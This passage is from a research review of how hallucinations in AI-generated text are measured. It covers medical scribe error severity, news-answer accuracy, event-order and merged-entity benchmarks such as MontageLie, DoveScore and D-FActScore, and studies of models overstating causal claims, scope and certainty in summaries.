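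The instructions to the reviewing model had a large effect on the count. When Claude Opus 5 was told to refute 1,295 of the proposed errors wherever it defensibly could, it upheld 9.3%. When asked what an informal reviewer would want corrected, it upheld 79.0% of the same errors. The full panel flagged 28% of the sampled notes under the strict standard and 97% under the lenient one. Both clinicians were shown 13 rejected errors and judged all of them genuine, so the published rates are probably too low.

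Under a written rubric that defines a critical error as one that would plausibly change clinical action or safety, 476 of 617 graded findings were critical. That share is a poor guide to scribe errors in general because the earlier filters had already removed most of the minor ones, so comparisons between groups of findings are more useful. The table matches the groups most relevant here to the closest kinds of error in the scheme introduced earlier.

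| Group of findings | Closest kind | Graded findings | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented dates and years | Entity error | 65 | 22% |
| Distorted diabetes test results | Entity error | 21 | 76% |
| Invented name or sex of the patient | Entity error | 93 | 85% |
| Missing or wrong allergy and medication details | Mostly omission | 111 | 86% |
| Diagnosis left out | Omission | 53 | 98% |
| Illness attributed to the wrong relative | Relation error | 18 | 61% |
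| Patient's account written up as an examination | Relation error | 42 | 100% |
| Plans or options recorded as done | Claim-strength error | 45 | 98% |

Entity errors varied widely in severity. Most invented dates did little harm, as when a scribe turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. But one note halved the dose of paracetamol, and another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. Invented names and sexes might be rarer in a clinic that gives the scribe patient records, which the researchers did not do.

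Recording a plan as done was nearly always a critical error, and it happened in all three products. One note recorded a heart tracing (an ECG) as performed when the patient still had to book it, and another listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. This is the closest these studies come to a severity figure for claim-strength errors. The count is probably low, because the panel upheld only 4.5% of the plans or possibilities that the search had flagged as overstated.

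Other serious errors attributed statements to the wrong source. Two scribes recorded what patients had reported over the telephone as examination findings, as if a doctor had observed them. On one call, the clinician said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note still had an examination section describing a rash.

The percentages are rough. All 18 findings about relatives came from one consultation, and the examination findings came from ten. The severity grades also came from a model. When the two clinicians regraded 32 findings, they gave the same grade as the model on 25 and differed by one level on the other seven.

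### News answers

Outside medicine, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, gives a rough indication of how serious errors are. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether they distinguished opinion from fact.

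The EBU reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. One answer can have both kinds of problem, so these percentages are not shares of all errors. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 81% of answers had a problem when minor issues were included.

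The sourcing category includes both missing attributions, which are omissions, and incorrect ones, which are closer to relation errors. For example, an answer might report a claim accurately but credit it to a broadcaster that never made it. The 31% figure combines the two, so it shows that sourcing problems are common but not how many are of each kind.

Gemini accounts for much of that figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants, according to the EBU. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. The assistants also improved on the BBC's own news, where the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37% in this one.

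In this study, a "significant issue" is a journalist's judgment of an answer's quality. The journalists did not estimate what a reader might do after believing the answer, and their figures can't be combined with the medical ones.

### What the severity figures cover

Even the medical studies define omissions and serious errors differently.

| Study | An omission is | An error is serious if | Omissions among serious errors |
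|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (2026 revision) | A needed action that the model did not recommend | All three doctors gave it the most severe rating | Over 80% |
| Asgari and colleagues | A relevant sentence of the conversation missing from the note | It could change diagnosis or treatment | 77% |
| Draper and colleagues | A clinical detail missing from the note | Four doctors gave it an average of 4 or more out of 5 | 60% |
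| Fox and colleagues | A fact missing from the whole note | It would plausibly change clinical action or safety | 35% |

The 35% figure counts critical findings in the groups that Fox and colleagues label as omissions, though some of these findings are invented allergy and medication details. It excludes findings that did not fit any group. The study's strict treatment of omissions probably explains much of the difference from the other studies, so the figure is weak evidence that newer scribes omit less.

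These figures all describe the harm an error could do if nobody corrected it, but doctors may catch some errors before they reach a patient. In an earlier test with planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*). Automatic judges did much worse on omissions than on added or altered facts.

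Doctors also leave out information. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians write treatment plans, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved the plans, but the physicians often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them. Fox and colleagues found that missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in 53 reference notes written by clinicians. So a high omission rate in a scribe's notes does not by itself show that doctors would have written safer notes.

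There is little evidence on how serious causal errors are. Asgari and colleagues classified 20 of the 191 hallucinated sentences in their study as causal errors, too few to estimate reliably how often such errors are serious. The other medical studies do not grade causal errors separately, and none of the four separately grades false quantifiers or invalid steps.

This gap also affects the omission figures, because a grader who looks at the final advice may record another kind of error as an omission. Suppose a model concludes from the study of Drug A that the drug is safe for all older adults, and so never suggests a kidney test before a patient starts it. A benchmark like NOHARM would count the missing test as an omission, even though the model left it out because of a false quantifier and an invalid step.

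## Wrong relations between real people, things and events

A text can wrongly connect real people, things and events in at least three ways, and atomic-fact scoring consistently has a chance of catching only one of them. In the table, "predicate" means the word or phrase that links a subject to an object.

| What goes wrong | Example | Can atomic-fact scoring catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predicate | "Maker B ran the study", when Maker B only funded it | Yes, if the verifier compares the verbs |
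| True facts about two people merged into one | A biography with one man's birth and his namesake's death | Usually not, because the evidence supports each fact |
| True events in a false order | "Scientists ran successful trials, then sequenced the virus's DNA" | Usually not, because both events happened |

As the Drug A answer showed, a verifier can catch a wrong predicate because the predicate stays in the same atomic fact as its subject and object. Checks that ignore the predicate, such as QuCo-RAG's count of how often two names appear together, miss many of these errors.

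### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) presents the MontageLie benchmark, which tests whether automatic checkers notice a false order of events. In one example, the source text has Mike hit Amy, the two break up, and Amy later go to the movies with John. In the false version, Amy goes to the movies with John, then Mike hits her and they break up. All three events happened, but the new order suggests that Mike hit Amy because she went out with John, which the source rules out.

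MontageLie has 1,303 items, 637 based on book chapters and 666 on television transcripts. Each item has a source text, averaging about 4,200 words, and a correct account of it, averaging about 260 words. The researchers made the false accounts in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the events from the correct account.
2. A program shuffles the events by a chosen amount.
3. A language model writes the false account one event at a time, with the instruction that each new event happens after everything already written.

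They fed in the events singly because models that received the whole shuffled list often failed to keep to its order.

The amount of shuffling depends on inversions, which are pairs of events in the wrong order. A list of *n* events contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so that is the largest possible number of inversions:

shuffle degree = inversions ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

The Ebola vaccine passage from the first section has four events, which make six pairs. Scientists sequenced the virus's DNA (A), identified possible vaccines (B) and ran successful trials (C), and the FDA approved a vaccine (D).

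| Order in the text | Pairs in the wrong order | Shuffle degree |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | None | 0 |
| A, C, B, D | B and C | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| C, A, B, D | A and C, B and C | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| D, C, B, A | All six | 6/6 = 1 |

Every item has four false accounts, ranging from heavily shuffled ("easy") to lightly shuffled ("extreme"). It also has a paraphrase of each account that keeps the meaning but tells the story differently, for instance through a flashback. The paraphrases are included because a true text can narrate events out of order, so a checker has to work out when each event happened according to the text, not just compare the order of the sentences.

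Two annotators checked a sample of 200 false accounts and 200 paraphrases. At every level of difficulty, at least 98% of the false accounts kept the original events intact, and at least 96% differed in meaning from the correct account. So the errors a checker has to find are almost all false connections between events.

| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
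| FActScore, with GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B, reading the whole text | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole text | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore, with GPT-4o mini | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than guessing and gave high scores to correct and false accounts alike. The same model did better, though still poorly, when it read the whole account beside the source (AUC 0.64), so splitting the text into facts removed information that the model could have used. Sentences preserve slightly more of the order than atomic facts do, which probably explains why AlignScore did a little better than FActScore.

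### Scoring the order as well as the facts

DoveScore, the last row of the table, is Zheng and colleagues' own repair. It first divides the facts in a text into descriptive facts, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", and event facts, such as "Dr. Lin submitted her resignation". A verifier checks both kinds against the source. A sorter, which is also a language model, then lists the supported events twice, once in the order the source gives them and once in the order the text gives them. The shuffle degree between the two lists determines the order score:

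order score = 1 − shuffle degree

DoveScore = α × (supported share of event facts) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (supported share of descriptive facts)

Here α is the share of all facts that are events. The false story about Amy contains three events and one descriptive fact, that she is beautiful, so α is ¾. The source supports all four facts, so the story's factual precision is 100%. But two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so the order score is ⅓ and the DoveScore is ¾ × 1 × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = 0.5.

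DoveScore's average AUC was almost 15 points higher than FActScore's. However, giving the same model the whole text achieved nearly all of that gain, and on the lightly shuffled accounts DoveScore did slightly worse than the best whole-text judge. Its practical advantage is that it scores facts and order separately, so a developer can see which went wrong.

The formula also gives only a small penalty for a single reversal in a long text. Zheng and colleagues suggest using DoveScore on medical reports, where "medication, then symptom relief" must not become "symptom relief, then medication". A report with ten events has 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the order score by only 1/45, or about 2%. A doctor might then draw the opposite conclusion about whether the medication worked, yet the swap would lower the report's score less than one trivial false fact would.

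*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a flat list of yes-or-no facts cannot express how an answer orders and groups its content, and that adding an event-order score gives the list one more signal but leaves it flat. For example, an order score can detect that two events are reversed, but not that the text has assigned one of them to the wrong person.

### Would stronger judges do better?

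MontageLie provides limited evidence about current systems. Language models generated the benchmark's texts, which are all in English and may contain patterns that ordinary misleading texts lack. The models that judged whole texts were GPT-4o mini, Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion. All are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

These limits affect the two main results differently. FActScore's failure comes from its design, so a better verifier would not fix it. Even a perfect verifier would find every fact true in both the correct and the false account, so both would score 100% and the AUC would be exactly 0.5. The whole-text result depends on the ability of the particular model used, and a current model could score much higher than 0.64. No published rerun of MontageLie with a frontier judge appears to exist.

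The closest newer test is *LongNovel* (2026), in which judges look for hallucinations in summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters. The sources run from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, and the planted errors include wrong relations, false causes and events in the wrong order. The judges include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the paper describes the benchmark as challenging for current models. But the planted errors also include wrong names, wrong numbers and invented events, sometimes with several kinds in one summary, and the main measure is whether a judge detects that a summary contains any error. A judge could therefore do well on that measure while missing many cases where events are in the wrong order.

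DoveScore also fails if its sorter gets the order of events in the source wrong. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the skill the sorter needs, using 360 short narratives, most of them personal stories set in Bangladesh. For every pair of events in a narrative, the models had to choose from 13 time relations, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps".

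The two best models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, were right on 75% and 73% of the pairs they answered. Always answering "before" would have been right on about 60% of the same pairs. Between narratives with 8 to 15 events and those with more than 40, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 82% to 69% and GPT-6 Luna's fell from 80% to 59%. Both models also left many pairs unanswered, mostly because they wrote rows of the answer table with one or two symbols too many or too few.

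DoveScore's sorter only has to choose between "before" and "after", which is easier than choosing among 13 relations. The models failed most often on flashbacks, where the text mentions the later event first. This is more worrying, because a sorter has to handle flashbacks correctly to distinguish a true story told out of order from a false one.

A judge that reads everything can also infer a connection that the text doesn't state. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that models reading sets of truthful posts often accepted a connection the posts did not establish. Acceptance rates were above 65% in 12 of the 14 models tested.

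### Two people with one name

A biography can score 100% on FActScore even when it merges two people into a man who never existed. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives an example written by Llama 2 13B Chat. Wikipedia has pages on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970, and the model's biography of "Dick Hanley" combined the swimmer's birth with the football figure's death. Each fact in it has support somewhere in Wikipedia, so FActScore counts them all as correct. Checking citations doesn't catch the error either, because every sentence can correctly cite a page about one of the two men.

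Their repair, D-FActScore, changes which evidence the verifier may use:

1. A model splits the biography into atomic facts.
2. It groups the facts that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. For each group, the system finds the one Wikipedia page that fits best.
4. The verifier checks every fact in the group against that page alone.

D-FActScore = facts supported by their own group's page ÷ all facts

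Suppose the Hanley biography contained ten facts, seven about the swimmer and three about the football figure. A reader would assume they were all about one man, so they would form a single group, and the swimmer's page would match it best. The three football facts would fail, giving a D-FActScore of 70%. If the biography had clearly introduced two men, there would be two groups and all ten facts could pass. In a real example from the paper, a biography of "John Hemming" combined facts about three people. Its FActScore was 100% and its D-FActScore was 71%.

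Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by 4.6 people on Wikipedia on average. They gave each model five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography based only on those passages. Annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
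| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama 2 scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama 2 was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps individual facts accurate, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person, so its score dropped the least between FActScore and D-FActScore.

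An automatic version produced the same ranking but found less of the problem. Llama 2's two scores differed by 16.4 points when annotators did the scoring and by 8.9 points when it was automatic. For ChatGPT, the differences were 6.2 and 2.4 points. The automatic version was almost perfect at counting the people a reader would see in the text, so it probably lost accuracy later, when it matched groups to pages or verified the facts.

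These models date from 2023, and the names were chosen to cause confusion, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models merge people. The method also works best with Wikipedia, where each person has a separate page. On the open web, a checker would first have to decide which pages are about the same person. For example, if a graduate student has a professional profile on one site and a list of papers on another, the checker has to establish that both are hers before combining them.

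D-FActScore complements the molecular facts described earlier, which add an identifying detail to each claim. A molecular fact such as "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" would also expose the error, but only if the rewriting model added "the swimmer" to a fact about the other man. If the model instead wrote "the football figure" because the date matched him, it would correct the mistake and so hide it. Grouping avoids this because it follows how a reader would understand the biography.

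More recent evidence of this kind of mix-up comes from video. In *OmniHalluc-L*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell when a claim attached something real in a long video to the wrong speaker, moment or scene. They wrote 1,800 pairs of claims about 638 videos. Both claims in a pair use the same evidence, but only one connects it correctly. The model sees one claim at a time and gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one.

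Under this rule, random guessing scores 25%, and a model that accepts every claim scores 0% even though it is right on half of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.5%, and the best open model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 41.6%. The same pairing would suit written texts, since a checker couldn't pass just by recognizing the names and events in a claim.

### Comparing triples

Neither event order nor grouping helps with a wrong predicate. For summaries, Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026), in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, compare predicates directly. A grammar parser turns the article, a human-written reference summary and the machine's summary into triples of subject, verb and object. It reduces words to their dictionary forms, so that "funded" matches "funds", and marks negated verbs, so that "did not approve" doesn't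 match "approved". One of the framework's measures, EF1, combines two shares:

precision = triples found in both the summary and the article ÷ triples in the summary

recall = triples found in both the summary and the reference ÷ triples in the reference

A second measure, the Relation Hallucination Index, rises with triples that the summary shares with the article and the reference. It falls with triples that appear in neither and with those the summary leaves out.

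The main weakness is that two triples match only if their words match. Suppose the article says that Maker B funded the study. A summary that says Maker B "financed" it is correct and one that says Maker B "ran" it is wrong, but both get the same penalty because neither verb matches "funded".

Even human-written summaries had an EF1 of only 0.29 on 400 news articles from XSum and a similar dataset, XL-Sum. The human summary is also the reference, so its recall is 1, and an EF1 of 0.29 means that, on average, at most 29% of its triples had a match in the article. Some of these summaries may add facts that the article lacks, but paraphrase must account for many of the unmatched triples. Human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which stay closer to the original wording, had an EF1 of 0.75.

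The four summarizers tested on XSum and XL-Sum had EF1 scores between 0.11 and 0.16. GPT-3.5, the newest, had the highest EF1 but the lowest score on the Relation Hallucination Index. Katwe and colleagues attribute the low index to relations that GPT-3.5 inserted, but a model that paraphrases more freely would also lose points. They report that the index separates the summarizers consistently, with statistically significant differences. This doesn't prove that lower-scoring summarizers produce more false relations.

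The parser also discards some relations before comparing them. It skips reporting verbs, such as "said", so it can't catch a summary that credits a statement to the wrong speaker. When the subject of a sentence is vague, it substitutes the first person, organization, place or group named in the sentence, which may not be the one the writer meant. TriQua and Enoki, discussed earlier, also use triples but check them against a text instead of requiring identical words, so paraphrase is less of a problem.

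### Finding relations before splitting

A splitter can also look for relations first and then write claims that preserve them. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a model decides whether each sentence contains anything checkable, rewrites the sentence to stand alone, lists the relations its meaning depends on, and then extracts the claims. The relations include attribution, cause, time, comparison and negation. Given "Scientists ran successful trials, then sequenced the virus's DNA", such a splitter could extract the claim that scientists sequenced the DNA after the trials, which a verifier could reject.

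The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow these steps, rewarding it when its claims led a fixed verifier to the right verdict and when another model judged the claims to be well formed. They compared it with other ways of splitting in six test settings, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 for supported and unsupported texts. All four rows use Llama 3.1 8B as the splitter:

| Splitting method | Macro-F1 | Claims per text |
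|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 65.5% | 22.9 |
| VeriScore's prompt | 69.8% | 8.3 |
| Four steps, without training | 69.2% | 7.8 |
| Four steps, with training | 71.8% | 8.1 |

Without training, the four steps did slightly worse than VeriScore, which has no separate step for relations. The advantage therefore came from the training. The published comparisons don't show how much the relation step contributed, because they vary the training and its rewards but never remove that step alone. The results also combine all kinds of error, so the trained model's two-point lead could come from better handling of names and dates.

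The method also works on one sentence at a time. It uses the two sentences on either side to replace words like "they", but looks for relations only within the rewritten sentence. If the text says "Scientists ran successful trials. They sequenced the virus's DNA the following year," the splitter may produce two claims that leave out the false order. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss relations that span sentences, and they did not test it on claims that require combining several facts. This gap is serious because FRANK's annotators found that errors in the links between statements made up a larger share of the errors in better summarizers. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* tries to close it by representing the whole answer as a graph, in which shared entities and qualifiers link facts that are far apart in the text.

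## Causal claims, quantifiers and certainty

A sentence can connect the right entities in the right order and still overstate the evidence. The table gives invented examples of the main ways this happens.

| What changes | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| An association becomes a cause | "People who took the drug fell less often." | "The drug prevented falls." |
| Cause and effect swap places | "Depression led patients to exercise less." | "Exercising less led to depression." |
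| "Some" or "most" becomes "all" or disappears | "Some patients improved." | "Patients improve." |
| The sample becomes everyone | "Adults over 65 tolerated the drug well." | "People tolerate the drug well." |
| A possibility becomes a fact | "The drug may cause drowsiness." | "The drug causes drowsiness." |

In "Patients improve", the word "patients" is a bare plural, a plural noun without a word such as "some" or "most" to specify how many. Linguists call such a sentence a generic. It can mean that some, most or nearly all patients improve, so a reader may infer more than the evidence supports.

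### One result in four wordings

Suppose that 100 patients took a drug for eight weeks and 60 of them improved. The study had no comparison group.

| Wording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Most of the patients in the study improved." | Supported | 60 is more than half of 100 |
| "Patients improve on the drug." | Too strong | Readers may take it to cover nearly all patients, including people unlike those in the study |
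| "All patients improve on the drug." | False | 40 patients did not improve |
| "The drug made most of the patients better." | Unsupported | They might have improved without it |

The second wording is the hardest to judge. Changing it to "Most patients improve on the drug" would help, but that still goes beyond the study. Even if the 100 patients were a random sample of everyone with the disease, the 95% confidence interval for the share who improve would be about 50% to 70%, so the true share could be barely half.

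### Why a verifier accepts them

To reject the fourth wording, a verifier has to notice something missing from the evidence. The study is about the right drug, the right patients and their improvement, so it closely resembles evidence that the drug worked. It also supports a weaker claim, which a verifier cannot record if it can answer only "supported" or "unsupported". *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (Wright, 2022) argues that true-or-false verdicts miss subtle changes that are common in science journalism. It proposes finding two texts that discuss the same information and measuring how the information changes between them.

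A splitter can also remove the word that makes a claim too strong. It might turn "All patients improved after taking the drug" into "The patients took the drug" and "The patients improved". A verifier would probably accept both, since neither contains "all". TriQua's qualifiers, described earlier, should prevent some of these losses.

A single exception can refute a universal claim, so a verifier also needs to search for exceptions. If it searches for the claim itself, as VeriScore does, "Drug A is safe for all older adults" will mostly bring up pages about the drug's safety in older people. To find an exception, it would have to search for something the claim doesn't mention, such as bleeding in people with kidney disease.

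Even a thorough search that finds no exception may prove little. If a drug seriously harms 1 in 500 users, the chance that a study of 400 users includes no such case is (499/500)⁴⁰⁰, or about 45%.

### Measuring the strength of a claim

Researchers who study exaggeration in science news have a scale for causal claims. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, use four levels, shown here with new examples:

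| Level | Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | "Drug A use had no link with falls." |
| 1 | Correlation | "Drug A users fell less often." |
| 2 | Conditional causation | "Drug A may prevent falls." |
| 3 | Causation | "Drug A prevents falls." |

A press release exaggerates if its main claim is at a higher level than the paper's. In 663 expert-labelled pairs of press releases and abstracts, 144 press releases (22%) exaggerated the finding, 113 (17%) played it down and 406 (61%) matched it.

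The best detector classified the two sentences separately and then compared their levels. Its macro-F1 over the three outcomes was 0.61, whereas always answering "same" would score about 0.25. It performed worst on direct causal claims. The detector used RoBERTa, a small model by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Classifying a single sentence is easier. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, used a classifier with a macro-F1 of 0.89 to study the conclusions of more than 80,000 medical abstracts. It treats phrases such as "lead to" as causal and "associated with" as correlational. They grouped "may" claims with correlational ones because earlier studies had found that general readers often can't tell the two apart. Wright and Augenstein's task is harder because it keeps "may" claims and correlational claims separate, and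 because a mistake about either sentence can make the comparison wrong.

These classifiers grade the wording of a claim, not the evidence for it. "Drug A prevents falls" is at level 3 whether it comes from an observational study or a large randomized trial. The scale also doesn't measure scope or direction, so "Drug A prevents falls in everyone" and "Falls make people stop taking Drug A" are both at level 3 too.

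*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores how far a claim overstates its evidence, from 0 for a well-stated claim to 1 for a clearly overstated one. The researchers took about 10,600 claims from the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers and compared them with the text, tables and figures in the rest of each paper. Eight language models supplied the reference scores, partly with the help of peer reviews.

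The best models tested without special training, including GPT-5-mini, reached an agreement of 0.49 with the reference scores, where 1 is perfect. A small model trained for the task reached 0.58. Models also produced the reference scores, so the test can't reveal overstatements that all of them missed. Two human evaluators checked 30 claims each, and their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62.

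James and colleagues also scored four versions of one claim against the same evidence, a set of experiments in which embeddings (lists of numbers that represent sentences) tended to move toward the origin during training. A version that claimed to "formally prove" this scored 0.85. One that called the movement "consistent" and added an unsupported benefit scored 0.6. A plain "we find" version scored 0.2, and one that began "our observations suggest" scored 0.1. This is a single case, and the versions differ in content as well as tone, but it shows that a model can respond to the strength of a claim when asked to.

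### Summaries that widen a study's conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models widen the scope of research findings. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarized 100 full medical articles.

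Two experts coded each text for three kinds of generalization:

- **Generic:** The text describes a result as true of a whole category, without a quantifier, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **Present tense:** A study found that coffee "did not result in" more of a certain irregular heartbeat, and the summary says that coffee "does not" increase it.
- **Action-guiding:** A finding becomes a recommendation, such as that doctors should consider a Mediterranean diet for certain patients.

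A text with at least one of these counted as generalized. A third researcher coded 100 texts without knowing their source, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

The researchers used three prompts. The simple one asked for a summary, the step-by-step one told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, and the accuracy one told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalized conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% contained one.

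| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

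Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model tested with that prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled the odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they did not test the idea.

Newer models mostly generalized more than older ones. According to the paper, ChatGPT-4o was 9 times as likely as the original abstracts to produce a generalized conclusion, and LLaMA 3.3 was 39 times as likely. These figures are ratios of odds, which can be much larger than ratios of percentages. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 produced generalized conclusions 89% of the time, compared with 20% for the abstracts. That percentage is about 4.5 times as high, but the odds are 32 times as high (89/11 ÷ 20/80). The published figure of 39 is also adjusted for the prompt and other settings.

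The paper recommends Claude for summarizing science because none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak, though, because its share of 40% was almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, which the paper counts as significantly different from the abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the full articles with expert summaries of the same 100 articles from NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Journal Watch is a demanding comparison because specialists write it for other specialists.

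The coding also treats mild and serious changes alike. In one abstract, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" and kept the population and the cautious verb, but its version still counts as an overgeneralization. Another abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "effective and safe" for that group, which drops the doses and duration and adds a claim about safety.

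Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, advises caution about Peters and Chin-Yee's conclusions, pointing to how they defined overgeneralization. They assessed only whether conclusions were broader than the source, not whether the broader conclusions were justified. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* said that a deeper analysis of prompts might have clarified the results.

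### Certainty in newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on 2026 models. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, but it measured changes in certainty rather than scope. Models paraphrased or rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. In one example, a report lists chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding on a chest X-ray, and the paraphrase presents it as the explanation.

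GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two sentences expressed more certainty, without knowing which was the original. These are the results for the largest model tested from each company:

| Model | News rewrites: more certain | News rewrites: less certain | Radiology paraphrases: more certain | Radiology paraphrases: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
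| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three raised the certainty of radiology sentences more often than they lowered it. In news rewrites, GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so newer models don't all exaggerate in every task. In news stories that people had written about the same findings, certainty changed in 24% of cases. This is only a rough comparison, because those writers may have had other information and goals.

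Certainty is hard to judge. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The judge model matched the average human view better than a typical person did, so the totals are more trustworthy than any single verdict.

Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences once, 20% became more certain than the original, and after five paraphrases 40% were. A note that passes through several AI tools could lose its hedging in the same way.

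Asking for accuracy did help in this study. Instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered news rewrites from 64% to 42%, averaged over five smaller models. The two studies also differ on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature of 0, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalizations, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. They measured different things in different models, but their results suggest that neither a prompt nor a temperature setting reliably fixes the problem.

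### Can models check causes and quantifiers?

No published test appears to keep the evidence fixed, change only a claim's quantifier and ask a fact-checking model for a verdict. For causal claims, the most direct recent evidence is in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on 17 medical hypotheses. Most of the models accepted every true hypothesis, but they rejected only 17% to 50% of the false ones.

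The reported rates suggest that 11 of the hypotheses were true and 6 were false, so a model that accepted all of them would have been right about 11. The best models were right about 14. The test is small and includes old models such as GPT-4o, but a model that tends to accept causal claims would miss overstatements.

Earlier tests, run on models that are now obsolete, gave similar results. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems in which a model must infer causes from correlations. Models did poorly on it without extra training, and *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes models' performance at this kind of inference as close to random.

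The evidence on bare plurals is indirect. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely one-sentence research conclusions applied, from 1 ("only to the people studied") to 5 ("all people"). When the conclusions used bare plurals or similar generics, biomedical researchers' ratings were about 0.5 points lower than laypeople's, while ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek's were 0.5 points higher.

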